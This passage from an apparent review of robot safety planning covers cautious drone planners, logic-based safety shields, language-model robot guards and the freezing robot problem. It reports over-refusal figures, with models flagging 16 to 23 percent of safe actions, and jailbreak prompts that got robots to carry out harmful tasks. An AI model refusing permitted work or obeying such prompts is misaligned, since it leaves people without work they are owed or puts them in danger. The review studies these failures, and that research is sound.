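| 0.2° | 6 of 10, 155.6 s | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The planner's handling of unknown space made little difference when the drone had a wide view. As the view narrowed, every successful planner became slower, and FLAP's lead over the reserve-path method grew from about 4 seconds to 16. FLAP's rules about looking are penalties that the planner weighs against other objectives, so they don't guarantee that the drone will look before it enters unknown space.

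SCOPE has a stricter rule that lets the drone move only where its whole safety box lies in observed free space. The planner draws an optimistic route to the goal, treating unknown cells as passable, but uses it only to decide where the drone should look next. It traces the route to the first position that breaks the rule, lists the unknown cells in the safety box there, and searches for a place from which the sensor could observe them. If the drone can't reach that viewpoint without breaking the rule either, the planner makes the viewpoint a new goal and works out what the drone must observe to get there.

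Yuan and colleagues ran 100 simulated tasks, 20 in each of five scenes. They compared SCOPE with three planners they rebuilt from published descriptions, because no public versions were available. CPA-search requires the drone to have observed its path in advance, but doesn't check the full space its body will sweep through. FOV-FMT*-search plans movements that stay within the sensor's field of view. OmniPlanner-TR keeps to observed free space and explores in the general direction of the goal. In the table, an arrival is safe if the drone never entered uncertified space, apart from grazing the edges of cells.

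| Planner | Goals reached | Safe arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| SCOPE, search only | 100 | 90 |
| SCOPE with smoothed flight paths | 100 | 85 |
| CPA-search | 79 | 1 |
| FOV-FMT*-search | 51 | 11 |
| OmniPlanner-TR | 51 | 51 |

OmniPlanner-TR comes closest to plain default-deny. All its arrivals were safe, but it failed to finish almost half the tasks, and its results depended heavily on the building. It reached all 20 goals in a set of rooms on one level and 18 of 20 in a cluttered hall. When the drone had to climb through a ceiling opening, it reached 12 of 20 goals if the opening was three metres wide and only one of 20 if it was half as wide. It reached none in a four-storey building. SCOPE's search version safely completed all 40 of the single-opening tasks, so a safe route existed each time, and OmniPlanner-TR's 27 failures there were cases of freezing.

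Yuan and colleagues trace the unsafe entries by SCOPE's search version to a simulator fault that made some cells flicker between occupied and free. The drone had at least 0.33 metres of clearance in every flagged case. They also prove that the planner will reach the goal if some finite series of safe observations makes that possible. The proof assumes unlimited computing time and that an observed cell never becomes unknown again, so it doesn't apply to a home, where people and doors move.

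The paper does not compare SCOPE's travel times with those of the other planners. In the four-storey building, SCOPE took 218.5 seconds on average when it could choose its next viewpoint while still flying to the current one, and 276.4 seconds when it had to stop at each. The faster flights covered more distance, 153 metres against 134, which again suggests that caution slows the robot mainly by making it stop.

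*UNSEEN* (Faraci, Camurri and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler form of the same idea. Every two seconds, the planner draws a route to the goal as if unknown space were free, then cuts it off at the edge of known space. In ten real flights through gaps between cardboard boxes, a drone with a single front-mounted camera unit reached its goal every time without a collision. The flights covered roughly 9 to 13 metres and took between 72 and 154 seconds, an average of about a tenth of a metre per second. Part of that slowness comes from speed limits that keep the camera image sharp. No other system was flown for comparison, so we can't tell from these flights how much comes from the rule about unknown space.

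The drone also has to keep textured surfaces in view, because it uses them to work out its own position. In a separate test, a planner that ignored this flew much faster, but its average position error was 1.62 metres, compared with 0.57. An error that large makes any rule about free space unreliable, because the cells marked as free are not where the robot thinks they are.

All three planners flew on drones, and the worst failures involved climbing, when a forward-facing camera can't cover the space the drone is about to enter. A wheeled robot mostly drives where its camera points, though it would face a similar problem when reversing. For ordinary rooms, the corridor test is probably the better guide, and in that test the pessimistic planner still reached its goal but took nearly twice as long. In the kitchen, the robot could drive around the island and confirm that the floor on the far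 side is empty. It could also circle the heap of cloth, but the map would still mark the heap as occupied, and no viewpoint would show what is under the blanket.

### When is a cell free enough?

These planners still need a rule for when the evidence is good enough to call a cell free. *Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (Korchi and Waga, 2026) derives one from the collision risk a designer will accept over a whole mission. Korchi and Waga set this risk at 5 percent and divide it equally among the map's cells. A 512 by 512 map has 262,144 cells, so each gets a very small share, and a cell counts as free only once its log-odds of being occupied fall to about −15.5. A reading that implies a 0.3 probability of occupancy lowers the log-odds by 0.847, so it would take 19 such readings in a row. Their simulated sensor is more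 informative and needs about three readings on average at the lowest noise level and eleven at the highest.

The robot scans until every cell it is about to enter has passed, or gives up after 32 scans in one place. It completed all 324 simulated missions without a collision, while a planner that took the shortest apparent route collided in 11.73 percent of them. The robot needed 123 scans per mission, compared with 48 for the shortest-route planner and 224 for a robot that always took four scans before moving. On a second set of maps, it completed 208 of 216 missions and ran out of time in the other eight, again without a collision.

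Korchi and Waga then gave individual cells a persistent bias, so the sensor made the same error every time it read a given cell. The robot completed none of 54 missions. Its rule relies on errors averaging out over repeated readings, which would not happen with the dark chair leg. More scans with the same sensor would only repeat the error, so the robot would need a different kind of sensor, or a person, to determine what is there.

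## A household robot whose safety rules mention things it cannot identify

A mapping robot only has to find out whether a cell is free. A household robot also follows rules about what the cells contain, such as people, knives and hot pans, and it can't always tell whether a rule applies. The invented robot in this example works in a kitchen, carries plates and cutlery, and can turn off the stove. A planner proposes its actions, and a shield checks each one against formal safety rules and blocks or replaces any that break them.

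### How a shield works

Roderick Bloem and others first proposed attaching a shield to a running system. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) adapted the idea to machines that learn by trial and error, which may try something dangerous before they learn not to. The shield can come before the learner and give it a list of safe actions, or come after the learner and correct only unsafe actions. Either way, it should forbid only actions that could endanger safety, a requirement the paper calls minimum interference.

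One rule for the kitchen robot is "never move fast while a person is near". It combines two atomic propositions, which are basic true-or-false statements. "Near" means that a person is within two metres, and "fast" means that the robot is moving at more than 0.25 metres per second. In linear temporal logic, which adds time to ordinary logic, the rule is

G ¬(near ∧ fast)

Here G means "at every moment", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Another operator, F, means "at some moment, now or later".

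The shield has to act before a violation becomes unavoidable. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. They compute the shield in advance as a game between the robot and its surroundings, in which the robot loses if it ever enters an unsafe state. They find every state from which the robot can avoid losing whatever the surroundings do, and the shield keeps the robot in those states.

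Suppose the kitchen robot is travelling at 1 metre per second and brakes at 1 m/s². It takes 0.75 seconds to slow to 0.25 metres per second and covers 0.47 metres while braking. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers another 1.2 metres. The robot therefore has to start braking when the person is about 3.7 metres away, so in many kitchens it would have to slow down for a person approaching from anywhere in the room.

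The game also needs a simplified model of how the surroundings can change, and the model must include everything the real surroundings might do. If the designer assumes that a person could appear anywhere at any moment, no fast movement is safe, so the robot has to move slowly everywhere, even in a kitchen where it recognizes every object.

### True, false and unknown

In Alshiekh and colleagues' shields, every proposition is either true or false. Later researchers have built shields that use probabilities or work with only partial information about the surroundings, and *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites several. A simpler way to represent a robot's uncertainty is to add a third truth value, "unknown".

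In the invented kitchen, a winter coat hangs over the back of a chair. The robot detects something about as tall as a seated person but cannot identify it, so the truth value of "near" is unknown. In the three-valued logic usually credited to the mathematician Stephen Kleene, an "and" statement is false if either part is false, true if both parts are true, and otherwise unknown. The negation of an unknown statement is also unknown.

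| Person near? | Robot moving fast? | Speed rule |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | Broken |
| True | False | Kept |
| False | True | Kept |
| False | False | Kept |
| Unknown | True | Unknown |
| Unknown | False | Kept |

Whether the shape is a coat or a person matters only if the robot is going to move fast. At low speed the robot keeps the rule either way, so a shield that evaluates the whole rule interferes less than one that stops the robot for every unidentified thing. When the shield can't determine whether an action would break the rule, the cautious choice is to block the action. For this rule, that has the same effect as treating the unidentified shape as a person (default-human).

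Three-valued logic can also cause false stops. A designer might write the speed limits as a single rule: either a person is near and the robot moves at no more than 0.25 metres per second, or no person is near and it moves at no more than 1. At 0.2 metres per second, the robot complies in both cases. But if it can't tell whether a person is near, each half of the rule evaluates to unknown, and so does the whole rule. A shield that blocks every unknown result would stop the robot even though it can't be breaking the rule.

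The remedy is to test each action twice, once assuming the shape is a person and once assuming it isn't, and to allow the action if it breaks no rule in either case. This takes more computation with each unidentified object, because each one doubles the number of combinations to test. Ten objects give 1,024 combinations.

### When caution means assuming that nobody is there

Under default-human, the robot would count the coat as a person in every rule. It should do so only where a person's presence would forbid an action. Where a person's presence would permit an action, the cautious assumption is that the coat is not a person.

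A designer can find the right assumption by writing each rule as a ban on a bad combination. The speed rule bans "a person is near and the robot is moving fast". The condition about the person has no "not" in it, so the robot should assume that a person is near. The rule "turn off the stove if no person is in the room" bans "the stove stays on and no person is in the room", so for this rule the robot should assume that the room is empty of people.

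The stove rule is realistic. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models can apply written rules to robots. In one example, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen unattended with the stove on. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro identified this as a fire hazard and proposed turning off the stove first.

In the hypothetical kitchen, the cook has gone upstairs and left a pan on the heat. The coat is the only thing in the room that could be a person.

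| The robot's assumption | If the shape is a coat | If the shape is a person |
|---|---|---|
| It is a person | The stove stays on with nobody there | The person goes on cooking |
| It is not a person | The robot turns off the stove | The robot turns off the stove during cooking |

Default-human is not always the cautious choice. Under it, the robot treats the coat as a person and leaves the stove on. If the robot assumed nobody was there, it would turn the stove off, and the worst likely result would be a cook annoyed at having to turn it on again.

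Default-human would avoid this mistake if it gave an unidentified object only the protections owed to a person, because supervising a stove isn't a protection. But the designer would then have to decide whether each mention of a person in the rules protects someone or permits something, so a single default for the object would no longer be enough. The broader principle of default-deny gives the right answer without this sorting, because it allows the stove to stay on only if the robot has positively identified someone in the room. A toddler alone in the kitchen would still satisfy the rule, so a better condition would be "an adult is attending to the stove."

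### Two rules, one coat

The speed rule and the stove rule need opposite assumptions about the same coat, but the robot can satisfy both rules by driving slowly to the stove and turning it off. It doesn't have to decide which assumption is true as long as some action is safe under both.

A problem arises if the chair is right beside the stove and the robot has a third rule, "never move the arm within half a metre of a person", because the robot can't reach the knob without moving its arm past the coat.

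| Action | If the shape is a coat | If the shape is a person |
|---|---|---|
| Reach past it and turn off the stove | Breaks no rule | Breaks the reaching rule |
| Leave the stove on | Breaks the stove rule | Breaks no rule |

If the robot could identify the shape, it would have an acceptable action in either case. Because it can't, its shield rejects both actions. The robot then falls back to its safe state and stands still, which leaves the stove on, just as if it had classified the coat as a person.

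If a shield must satisfy all its rules and the assumptions behind them leave no action that does, adding more logic doesn't remove the conflict. The designer can give the robot another option, such as a switch that cuts the stove's power remotely, or let it move to where it can see the shape from behind. The designer can also rank the rules. A fire is worse than a slow, light touch from a robot arm, so the stove rule could take priority if the arm moves gently enough.

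Sermanet and colleagues cite a similar fictional case, Isaac Asimov's 1942 story *Runaround*. A robot on Mercury has an order to fetch fuel from a pool but senses danger to itself there, and it runs in circles because neither obedience nor self-preservation prevails. It stops circling when a man deliberately puts himself in danger, because the law about protecting humans outranks the laws about obedience and self-preservation. A ranking resolves a conflict only when one rule clearly outranks the other, and the robot in the kitchen doesn't know which of its two rules is at stake.

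### Doing nothing breaks no "never" rule

A robot that never moves also never moves fast near a person, so it satisfies the speed rule forever. It fails at its job, which the designer could write as

F table_set

meaning that at some moment the table will be set.

Alshiekh and colleagues build their shields only from safety rules, which require that something bad never happens. If a robot breaks such a rule, the violation shows up after a finite time. "Eventually set the table" is not a safety rule, because however long the robot has waited, it might still set the table later. No monitor can ever detect a violation, and a shield built from safety rules doesn't enforce this rule.

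Unidentified objects can then leave the robot with no useful action it is allowed to take. Suppose the coat hangs beside the dining table and the robot has to lay the table for dinner.

| Proposed action | Safety rule | Result if the coat may be a person |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the table at normal speed | Never move fast while a person is near | Blocked |
| Drive there slowly with the plates | Never carry breakable things within a metre of a person | Blocked |
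| Lay out the knives | Never hold a blade within a metre of a person | Blocked |
| Pull the chair out of the way | Never move a chair that someone is sitting on | Blocked |
| Wait | None | Allowed |

Each rule is reasonable by itself, and each block follows the principle of minimum interference, because the blocked action could hurt someone if the shape were a person. But the shape is a harmless coat and there is a safe way to set the table, so the robot's failure to do it counts as freezing.

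Adding a deadline makes the failure detectable. A shield can include the rule "Set the table within 30 minutes" because an observer can tell when the robot has broken it. If the coat leaves no permitted way to set the table, the computer will find that the robot can't satisfy all the rules together. The table still won't get set, but the designer will learn about the conflict before the robot is in someone's kitchen.

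Safety tests can reward idleness in the same way. *Look Before You Jump In*, the benchmark of household hazards described earlier, has 91 hazardous scenes and 12 safe ones. When its researchers left the simulated robot idle in all of them, it caused no harm and completed no task. A harm rate is therefore of little use in judging a robot without a measure of how much harmless work the robot gets done.

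### A formal guard on a language-model robot

Many experimental robots now get their plans from a large language model, or from a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. These models can refuse a task without any formal rule. Researchers have also combined such models with formal rules. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023), for example, enforces temporal-logic constraints on robots that follow language instructions.

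*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents a guard called RoboGuard. It has three general rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas. OpenAI's GPT-4o reads these rules and the robot's current map, which lists places and recognized objects, and writes temporal-logic rules for that setting. A conventional program then checks the robot's plan step by step. If the plan breaks a rule, the guard replaces the plan with one that satisfies the rules.

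The tests covered seven kinds of harmful behavior, such as colliding with a person or blocking an emergency exit. With prompts designed to get past the planner's own refusals, the robot carried out 92.3 percent of the harmful requests in simulation without the guard and 2.3 percent with it. On a real wheeled robot, the guard cut the rate from 100 percent to zero. All ten harmless tasks succeeded with and without the guard.

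Ten tasks are too few to rule out a moderate rate of false stops. If the guard wrongly blocked one harmless task in ten, it would still allow all ten about 35 percent of the time. The tasks were also easy ones, such as finding objects and inspecting ordinary areas.

The guard's rules also depend on what is in the map. In one test, the planner received an instruction to collide with a person, but the map contained no people, so the guard produced no rule about them and let the robot explore. Once the robot had found a person and added them to the map, the guard produced a rule that kept the robot away from them. The exploring was harmless, but a person the robot failed to recognize would never have triggered the rule. RoboGuard is therefore default-permit for people missing from the map, which also means that unidentified coats would cause few false stops. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge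 that the guard needs an accurate map and would fail if the map were badly compromised.

### Hazards accepted and harmless tasks refused

*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested planning agents on 450 hazardous tasks and 300 safe ones in simulated homes. Many of the tasks come in pairs, such as microwaving an egg, which could explode, and its safe counterpart, microwaving a potato. Of nine agents running on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, the most cautious rejected only 10 percent of the hazardous tasks that spelled out each action.

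GPT-4 then inspected every planned step and halted the robot if a step looked unsafe. This blocked some hazardous actions but also caused "substantial over-rejection on safe tasks". It made almost no difference on long tasks, where the danger came from the order of the steps, such as leaving a tap running while doing something else. *RoboSafe* (2025), which tests a later guard on the same benchmark, also measures both the refusal of harmful instructions and success on harmless ones.

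*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest figures for both errors. It tested nine language models on 500 safe and 500 unsafe household actions. For each action, the models were given a written description of the surroundings and asked whether the action was safe. For example, wiping a stove burner is safe if the burner is cold and unsafe if it is hot. Most of the models are older than the current flagships. The table shows seven of the nine.

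| Model | Unsafe actions judged safe | Safe actions judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-pro | 0.8% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.6% | 16.0% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 3.6% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 10.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.8% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.4% | 40.4% |

The three models that missed the fewest hazards rejected between 16 and 23 percent of the safe actions. Qwen3-4B, a small model, did badly on both measures, so a high rate of false alarms doesn't guarantee that a model will catch the hazards.

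These false alarms would add up over a task. The long tasks in the same benchmark average about 21 steps. If a robot checked every step with Gemini-3-pro, and the errors were independent, only about one harmless task in 220 would finish without a false alarm. With Qwen3-32B, about one in four would. The real figures would probably be better, because Farag and colleagues chose their 1,000 examples for variety, and a model that accepts one ordinary step is likely to accept similar ones. Their prompt also included a general safety reminder, which may have made the models more likely to flag harmless steps.

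Farag and colleagues also had the models plan 243 long tasks, each with at least one safe solution. In one version, a model reviewed its own plan for hazards and revised it before carrying it out. For GPT-5-mini, this raised the share of plans without a hazard from 60.9 to 70.0 percent, but lowered the share of tasks completed from 79.8 to 60.9 percent. The share of tasks completed with a hazard-free plan fell from 53.1 to 48.2 percent. With the same review, Claude-Sonnet-4.5 completed only slightly fewer tasks, and its share completed with a hazard-free plan rose from 53.5 to 63.8 percent. An extra check that makes plans safer can therefore raise or lower the share of tasks completed safely, depending on the model that performs it.

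### From judging to acting

GPT-6 Astra recognized a danger and still hit the cat, and other models' caution also fails when they control a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) compares how often models refuse the same harmful tasks in text and when controlling a two-armed robot. Two models that had refused 76 and 100 percent of the text requests refused none of their 201 trials on the real robot. These results measure only missed hazards, not refusals of harmless tasks.

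*Look Before You Jump In* measures both harm and useful work, with newer models. Twelve vision-language models received camera images and controlled a simulated robot arm at a kitchen table. The hazardous tasks could not be completed safely, so refusing was the right response. The 12 harmless tasks involved similar actions, such as closing a microwave with nothing in the way. Each model tried each harmless task three times.

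| Model | Caused harm in hazardous scenes | Refused because of the danger | Completed harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 23.8% | 72.2% | 91.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 26.0% | 72.2% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31.1% | 59.3% | 83.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.2% | 56.8% | 86.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 69.6% | 8.4% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 2.9% | 3.3% | 8.3% |

Qwen3-VL-235B caused the least harm of all the models because it failed at most tasks, dangerous or not, though it rarely refused any. Gemini 4 Argon refused dangerous tasks as often as any model and completed more harmless tasks than any other, so refusing dangerous tasks doesn't have to make a robot less useful.

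The last column doesn't distinguish between refusing a harmless task and trying it but failing. Claude Fable 5.2 didn't complete 9 of its 36 harmless runs. Some of those 9 may have been refusals, because it usually managed to carry out the hazardous tasks it didn't refuse. But the harmless tasks may just have been harder, since about four-fifths of its harmful runs involved putting medicine or cleaning products near food, a child or a kitten, which is physically easy.

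Reminding the models that the people and animals in the images were living beings raised the average refusal rate in hazardous scenes from 27.3 to 36.6 percent and lowered harm from 37.4 to 30.4 percent. The researchers compared these prompts only in hazardous scenes, so the comparison doesn't show whether the reminder also made the models refuse harmless tasks more often.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks don't settle the question either. In the first, Sermanet and colleagues report that a model given the best set of written rules agreed with human judgments 84.3 percent of the time. That figure doesn't separate reckless errors from overcautious ones. In the second, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, told models about a robot's physical limits, such as its maximum load, and asked them to point at suitable objects in an image.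 Models broke the limits in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases. The measure counts only forbidden objects that a model points at, so a model that pointed at nothing would get a perfect score.

### Do unrecognized objects cause the refusals?

None of these studies isolates unrecognized objects as a cause of refusal. In *CAPSafe*, the model receives a written description that identifies every object and its state. Farag and colleagues deliberately left out perception, so the false alarms in their results come from faulty reasoning about known things. In *SafeAgentBench*, five of the nine agents receive a list of visible objects from the simulator, which always identifies them correctly.

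*Look Before You Jump In* requires the models to interpret images. An agent misidentified the victim or the hazard in 8.7 percent of the harmful runs, for instance by taking a baby for a doll. In nearly half of the harmful runs, it never mentioned the victim or the hazard. When the researchers replaced the names of objects in the instructions with vague descriptions such as "the brown shape", the share of harmful runs with a misidentification rose from 4.4 to 13.6 percent. Uncertainty about an object can therefore lead to missed hazards, but these results don't measure how often it makes a robot refuse harmless work.

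The closest evidence on refusals comes from *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (2026), which describes a system that separates tasks a robot should reject from those it can do safely by taking a different path. A robot carrying a full cup, for example, may be able to go around a laptop instead of refusing to move the cup. When the researchers removed the visual information that tied the model's reasoning to the scene, the system again rejected many tasks that were harmless or had an avoidable hazard. So missing visual information can cause false stops. But the researchers removed it for the whole scene, whereas the kitchen robot recognizes the table, the plates and the stove, and is unsure only about the coat.

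A direct test would use pairs of scenes that differ only in the object hanging on a chair. One scene would have a coat that the robot's detector recognizes, and the other an equally harmless object that it fails to classify. The difference in refusals would measure the effect of not recognizing the object. A third scene, with a person under the unclassified object, would show how many hazards the robot would miss without those extra refusals.

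## The Caltech cafeteria experiments and the freezing robot problem

The drones described earlier got stuck because of space their cameras couldn't cover, but a robot can also freeze when it sees and correctly identifies everything around it. In a crowded room, a planner that tries to stay clear of every person may find no path, even though people are walking through the same crowd without difficulty. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, named this the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, "the planner decides that all forward paths are unsafe", and the robot stops or makes needless evasive moves.

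Peter Trautman then spent about three months testing a remedy in a student dining hall at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). Trautman, Ma and colleagues described the work in a conference paper, *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2013), and in a 2015 journal article. Trautman's doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), covers both the mathematics and the experiments.

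### Why better prediction is not enough

A planner has to predict where people will be by the time the robot reaches them. A simple method assumes each person keeps walking at the same velocity, with uncertainty that grows the further ahead it predicts.

Suppose a person half a metre wide is walking down the middle of a corridor three metres wide, towards a robot that is also half a metre wide. The person may drift sideways, so the standard deviation of their predicted position grows by 0.2 metres for every second of prediction, and the planner avoids everything within two standard deviations. The free strip on each side starts at 1.25 metres wide and shrinks by 0.4 metres per second. About 1.9 seconds into the prediction, both strips are too narrow for the robot, and the planner treats the whole corridor as blocked by one person.

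Many researchers tried to prevent this by modelling individual walkers more accurately. Others capped the uncertainty, because the robot would plan again a moment later with fresh measurements. Trautman accepts that both approaches help in sparse crowds but argues that they fail in dense ones even if the predictions are perfect.

His argument starts from the expected cost of a path for the robot:

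J(f_R) = ∫ c(f_R, f_1, …, f_n) p(f_1, …, f_n | z) df

Here f_R is the robot's path, f_1 to f_n are the paths of n people, and z is the sensor data so far. The cost c is the length of the robot's path plus penalties for collisions, and p is the probability that the people take those paths. The planner chooses the path with the lowest J.

If the planner knows exactly where everyone will walk, all the probability falls on the true paths, z̄_1 to z̄_n, and the integral reduces to

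J(f_R) = c(f_R, z̄_1, …, z̄_n)

The people's paths are now fixed, whatever the robot does. Each extra person takes up more of the floor and can't improve any path, so the best path gets worse as the crowd grows. Trautman adds that uncertainty can only make it worse. That is true on average, because less information doesn't help a planner, but in a particular case uncertainty can make a blocked path look partly open.

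For example, suppose three people now walk towards the robot in the corridor, side by side and evenly spaced. They take up 1.5 metres, leaving four gaps of 37.5 centimetres, all too narrow for the robot. But if the people on the left and right each move 17.5 centimetres outwards and the one in the middle moves 35 centimetres to the right, the robot can pass between the left and middle person with 20 centimetres to spare on each side. People routinely make such adjustments for each other, but a planner that treats their paths as fixed excludes this solution.

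"Perfect" prediction here means knowing the paths people would take if they ignored the robot. A truly perfect prediction would include their reaction to it. Trautman also writes that individual prediction and its uncertainty have "little to do with" freezing. This goes too far, because uncertainty alone closed the corridor in the example with one person. He does show that removing the uncertainty isn't enough to prevent freezing.

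### Predicting the robot and the people together

Trautman's remedy is to treat the robot as one more member of the crowd and predict everyone's paths jointly, with a method he and Krause called interacting Gaussian processes. He rejects the alternative of letting the planner assume that people will get out of the way of any path it picks, because that would produce "an obnoxious robot", and a potentially dangerous one.

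A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves, usually smooth ones. Trautman fits such distributions to recorded walking paths, which gives a range of likely paths for each person, and he uses another for the robot. He then multiplies these separate predictions by a term ψ that penalizes closeness:

p(f_R, f_1, …, f_n | z) = (1/Z) ψ(f_R, f_1, …, f_n) p(f_R | z_R) p(f_1 | z_1) … p(f_n | z_n)

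The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. For each pair of walkers at each moment, ψ contains the factor

1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²)

where d is the distance between the two, h sets how much room they need, and α, usually between 0.9 and 0.99, sets the strength of the penalty. If α is 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when both would be in the same spot, 0.40 when they are a distance h apart, and 0.99 at three times that distance.

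Suppose that without the robot, a person would be ten times as likely to walk straight on as to step aside. If the robot and the person both go straight on, they collide, and that combination scores 1 × 0.01 = 0.01. If the person steps aside by a distance h, the combination scores 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04, making it four times as probable as the collision. Combinations in which the robot swerves are scored the same way, so neither the robot nor the person has automatic priority.

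The planner picks the most probable combination of paths, the robot takes the next step of its own path, and the planner recalculates about ten times a second. If someone keeps walking straight at the robot, the new observations gradually outweigh the expectation that the person will yield, and the robot goes around them. A multi-goal version also allows for uncertainty about each person's destination, which might be the pizza station or the soda fountain, for example.

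Trautman first tried the method on video of pedestrians outside a university building in Zurich. In ten scenes, he gave the planners the same start and destination as a real pedestrian who had walked through a crowd. The joint planner's paths averaged 370 pixels, compared with 378 for the pedestrians and 403 for a planner that expected no cooperation. This showed that the joint planner could anticipate gaps, but the people in the video were making room for a pedestrian, so the test didn't show whether people would do the same for a robot.

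### 488 runs through the lunch crowd

Trautman sent a wheeled robot across six metres of the Caltech cafeteria during lunch, at no more than 0.3 metres per second. Overhead cameras tracked the diners, and to save time the planner accounted for only the five people most likely to collide with the robot. An early version was so slight that people overlooked it in crowds denser than 0.3 people per square metre. To make it more noticeable, Trautman gave it camera arms, a tablet computer for a face and a sun hat.

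He compared four planners with human drivers, who steered the robot by remote control in 85 runs. Two used joint prediction, one with a single goal for each person and the other with several. The noncooperative planner used the same multi-goal predictions of individual paths but did not account for people reacting to the robot. The reactive planner, which made 80 runs, could only drive straight ahead, at the highest speed that kept the estimated probability of a collision below 0.3.

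Trautman walked a few metres from the robot and stopped it if it came within a metre of a person or object and neither side seemed to be avoiding the collision. He counted each run he stopped for this reason as unsafe.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe runs | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative | 126 | 80 | 63% |
| Joint, single goal | 89 | 25 | 28% |
| Joint, multi-goal | 108 | 21 | 19% |

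The noncooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as the multi-goal planner and more than twice as often as the single-goal one. It was too cautious about people to find an acceptable path through the crowd. As a result, the robot often crept along the edge of the room, where it couldn't steer precisely enough to avoid the walls. It seldom failed by standing still.

These ratios probably overstate the benefit of joint prediction, because the noncooperative planner ran in dense crowds more often. Trautman grouped the runs by average density, and 46 percent of the noncooperative planner's runs fell into the four densest groups, compared with 19 percent of the multi-goal planner's. If the multi-goal planner had run in the noncooperative planner's mix of crowds and kept its own failure rate in each group, it would have been unsafe in about 32 percent of runs. This adjustment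 reduces the multi-goal planner's advantage from threefold to twofold, and the single-goal planner's from a factor of 2.3 to 1.5. The adjusted figures are rough, because some groups contain only two or three runs. But a clear difference remains between runs of similar density. In one middle group, the noncooperative planner was unsafe in 12 of 16 runs and the multi-goal planner in 2 of 13.

Trautman also reports that the multi-goal planner performed comparably with human drivers at densities near one person per square metre, where people stand shoulder to shoulder. He was comparing how long completed runs took, and he had so few in dense crowds that he pooled all those between 0.6 and 1.0 people per square metre. Above 0.8, all the planners in the table consistently failed, and in the two densest groups he had to stop the multi-goal planner in all five of its runs. He never had to stop the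 human drivers, though they also found such crowds extremely difficult.

The reactive planner came closest to literal freezing. In a dense crowd it hardly moved until enough people had left, so Trautman recorded no runs with an average density above 0.55 people per square metre. That figure is only a rough threshold, because the average includes the time after the crowd thinned out. The planner was also bound to stop often because it couldn't steer around anyone.

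There are other reasons for caution. Trautman designed the joint planners and decided when a run had become unsafe, presumably knowing which planner was in control. His presence beside the robot may have changed how people behaved. He mentions about 800 attempts, of which nearly 500 entered the data, and the comparison could be biased if he discarded more attempts for some planners than others. All the runs took place in one dining hall with a slow robot, so the densities at which the planners failed may not apply elsewhere.

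### How later studies measure freezing

Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) tried to reduce freezing without relying on people to cooperate. Their planner, *Frozone*, predicts where approaching pedestrians will close off the robot's path and steers around that area early. They count a robot as frozen if it gets stuck or swings back and forth for more than ten seconds. In one simulated test, where a pedestrian walked towards the robot from three metres away and stopped in front of it, three earlier planners froze every time and Frozone never did. However, they tested freezing with only one pedestrian at a time, and they concede that a robot cannot avoid freezing altogether without human cooperation.

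Newer studies use other measures. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal, 2026) reports the share of time a robot spends below a low speed. The study simulated 11 to 21 pedestrians in nine square metres, or up to 2.33 people per square metre. ORCA, a standard method that assumes each party does half the avoiding, froze more as the crowd grew. The share of its runs that reached the goal without a collision fell from 95 to 75 percent, even though it was given everyone's exact position and velocity. For the study's own planner, which was trained by trial and error, that share fell from 96 to 86 percent, and the robot was frozen less than 1 percent of the time.

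In *HiCrowd*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) count only time at zero speed as freezing. Their robot looks for a group heading in a suitable direction and follows it, as people do in dense crowds. They report less freezing than with earlier planners, both in simulations where pedestrians reacted to the robot and in simulations where pedestrians followed recorded paths and ignored it. The robot also travelled through real crowds at a museum and at Expo 2025 in Osaka.

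Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *TASC*, measure freezing by the share of runs that exceed a 20-second limit. In their simulations, fewer than 0.5 percent of runs timed out, but collisions rose from 4.5 percent of runs with five pedestrians to 17.4 percent with ten. They then made the robot stop driving forward whenever a collision might be less than two seconds away. With ten pedestrians, collisions rose to 30.9 percent and timeouts to 14 percent, because people walked into the stationary robot. The simulated pedestrians could steer around the robot but never slowed down for it. Malmir and colleagues still consider a brief stop the safer failure around real people.

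The results are hard to compare because the four studies measure freezing differently. A robot that stands still for 9 seconds of an 18-second trip hasn't frozen by the *Frozone* definition and hasn't timed out in *TASC*, but the other two studies would record 50 percent freezing. None of the four measures accounts for whether the robot had a safe way forward, so they can count sensible waiting as freezing.

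### Who has to make room?

A robot that relies on people to yield may finish its work sooner by making theirs harder. In the dining hall, Trautman measured the robot's safety and travel time, but not whether it delayed the diners. His method doesn't give the robot priority, but the diners hadn't chosen to share the room with it.

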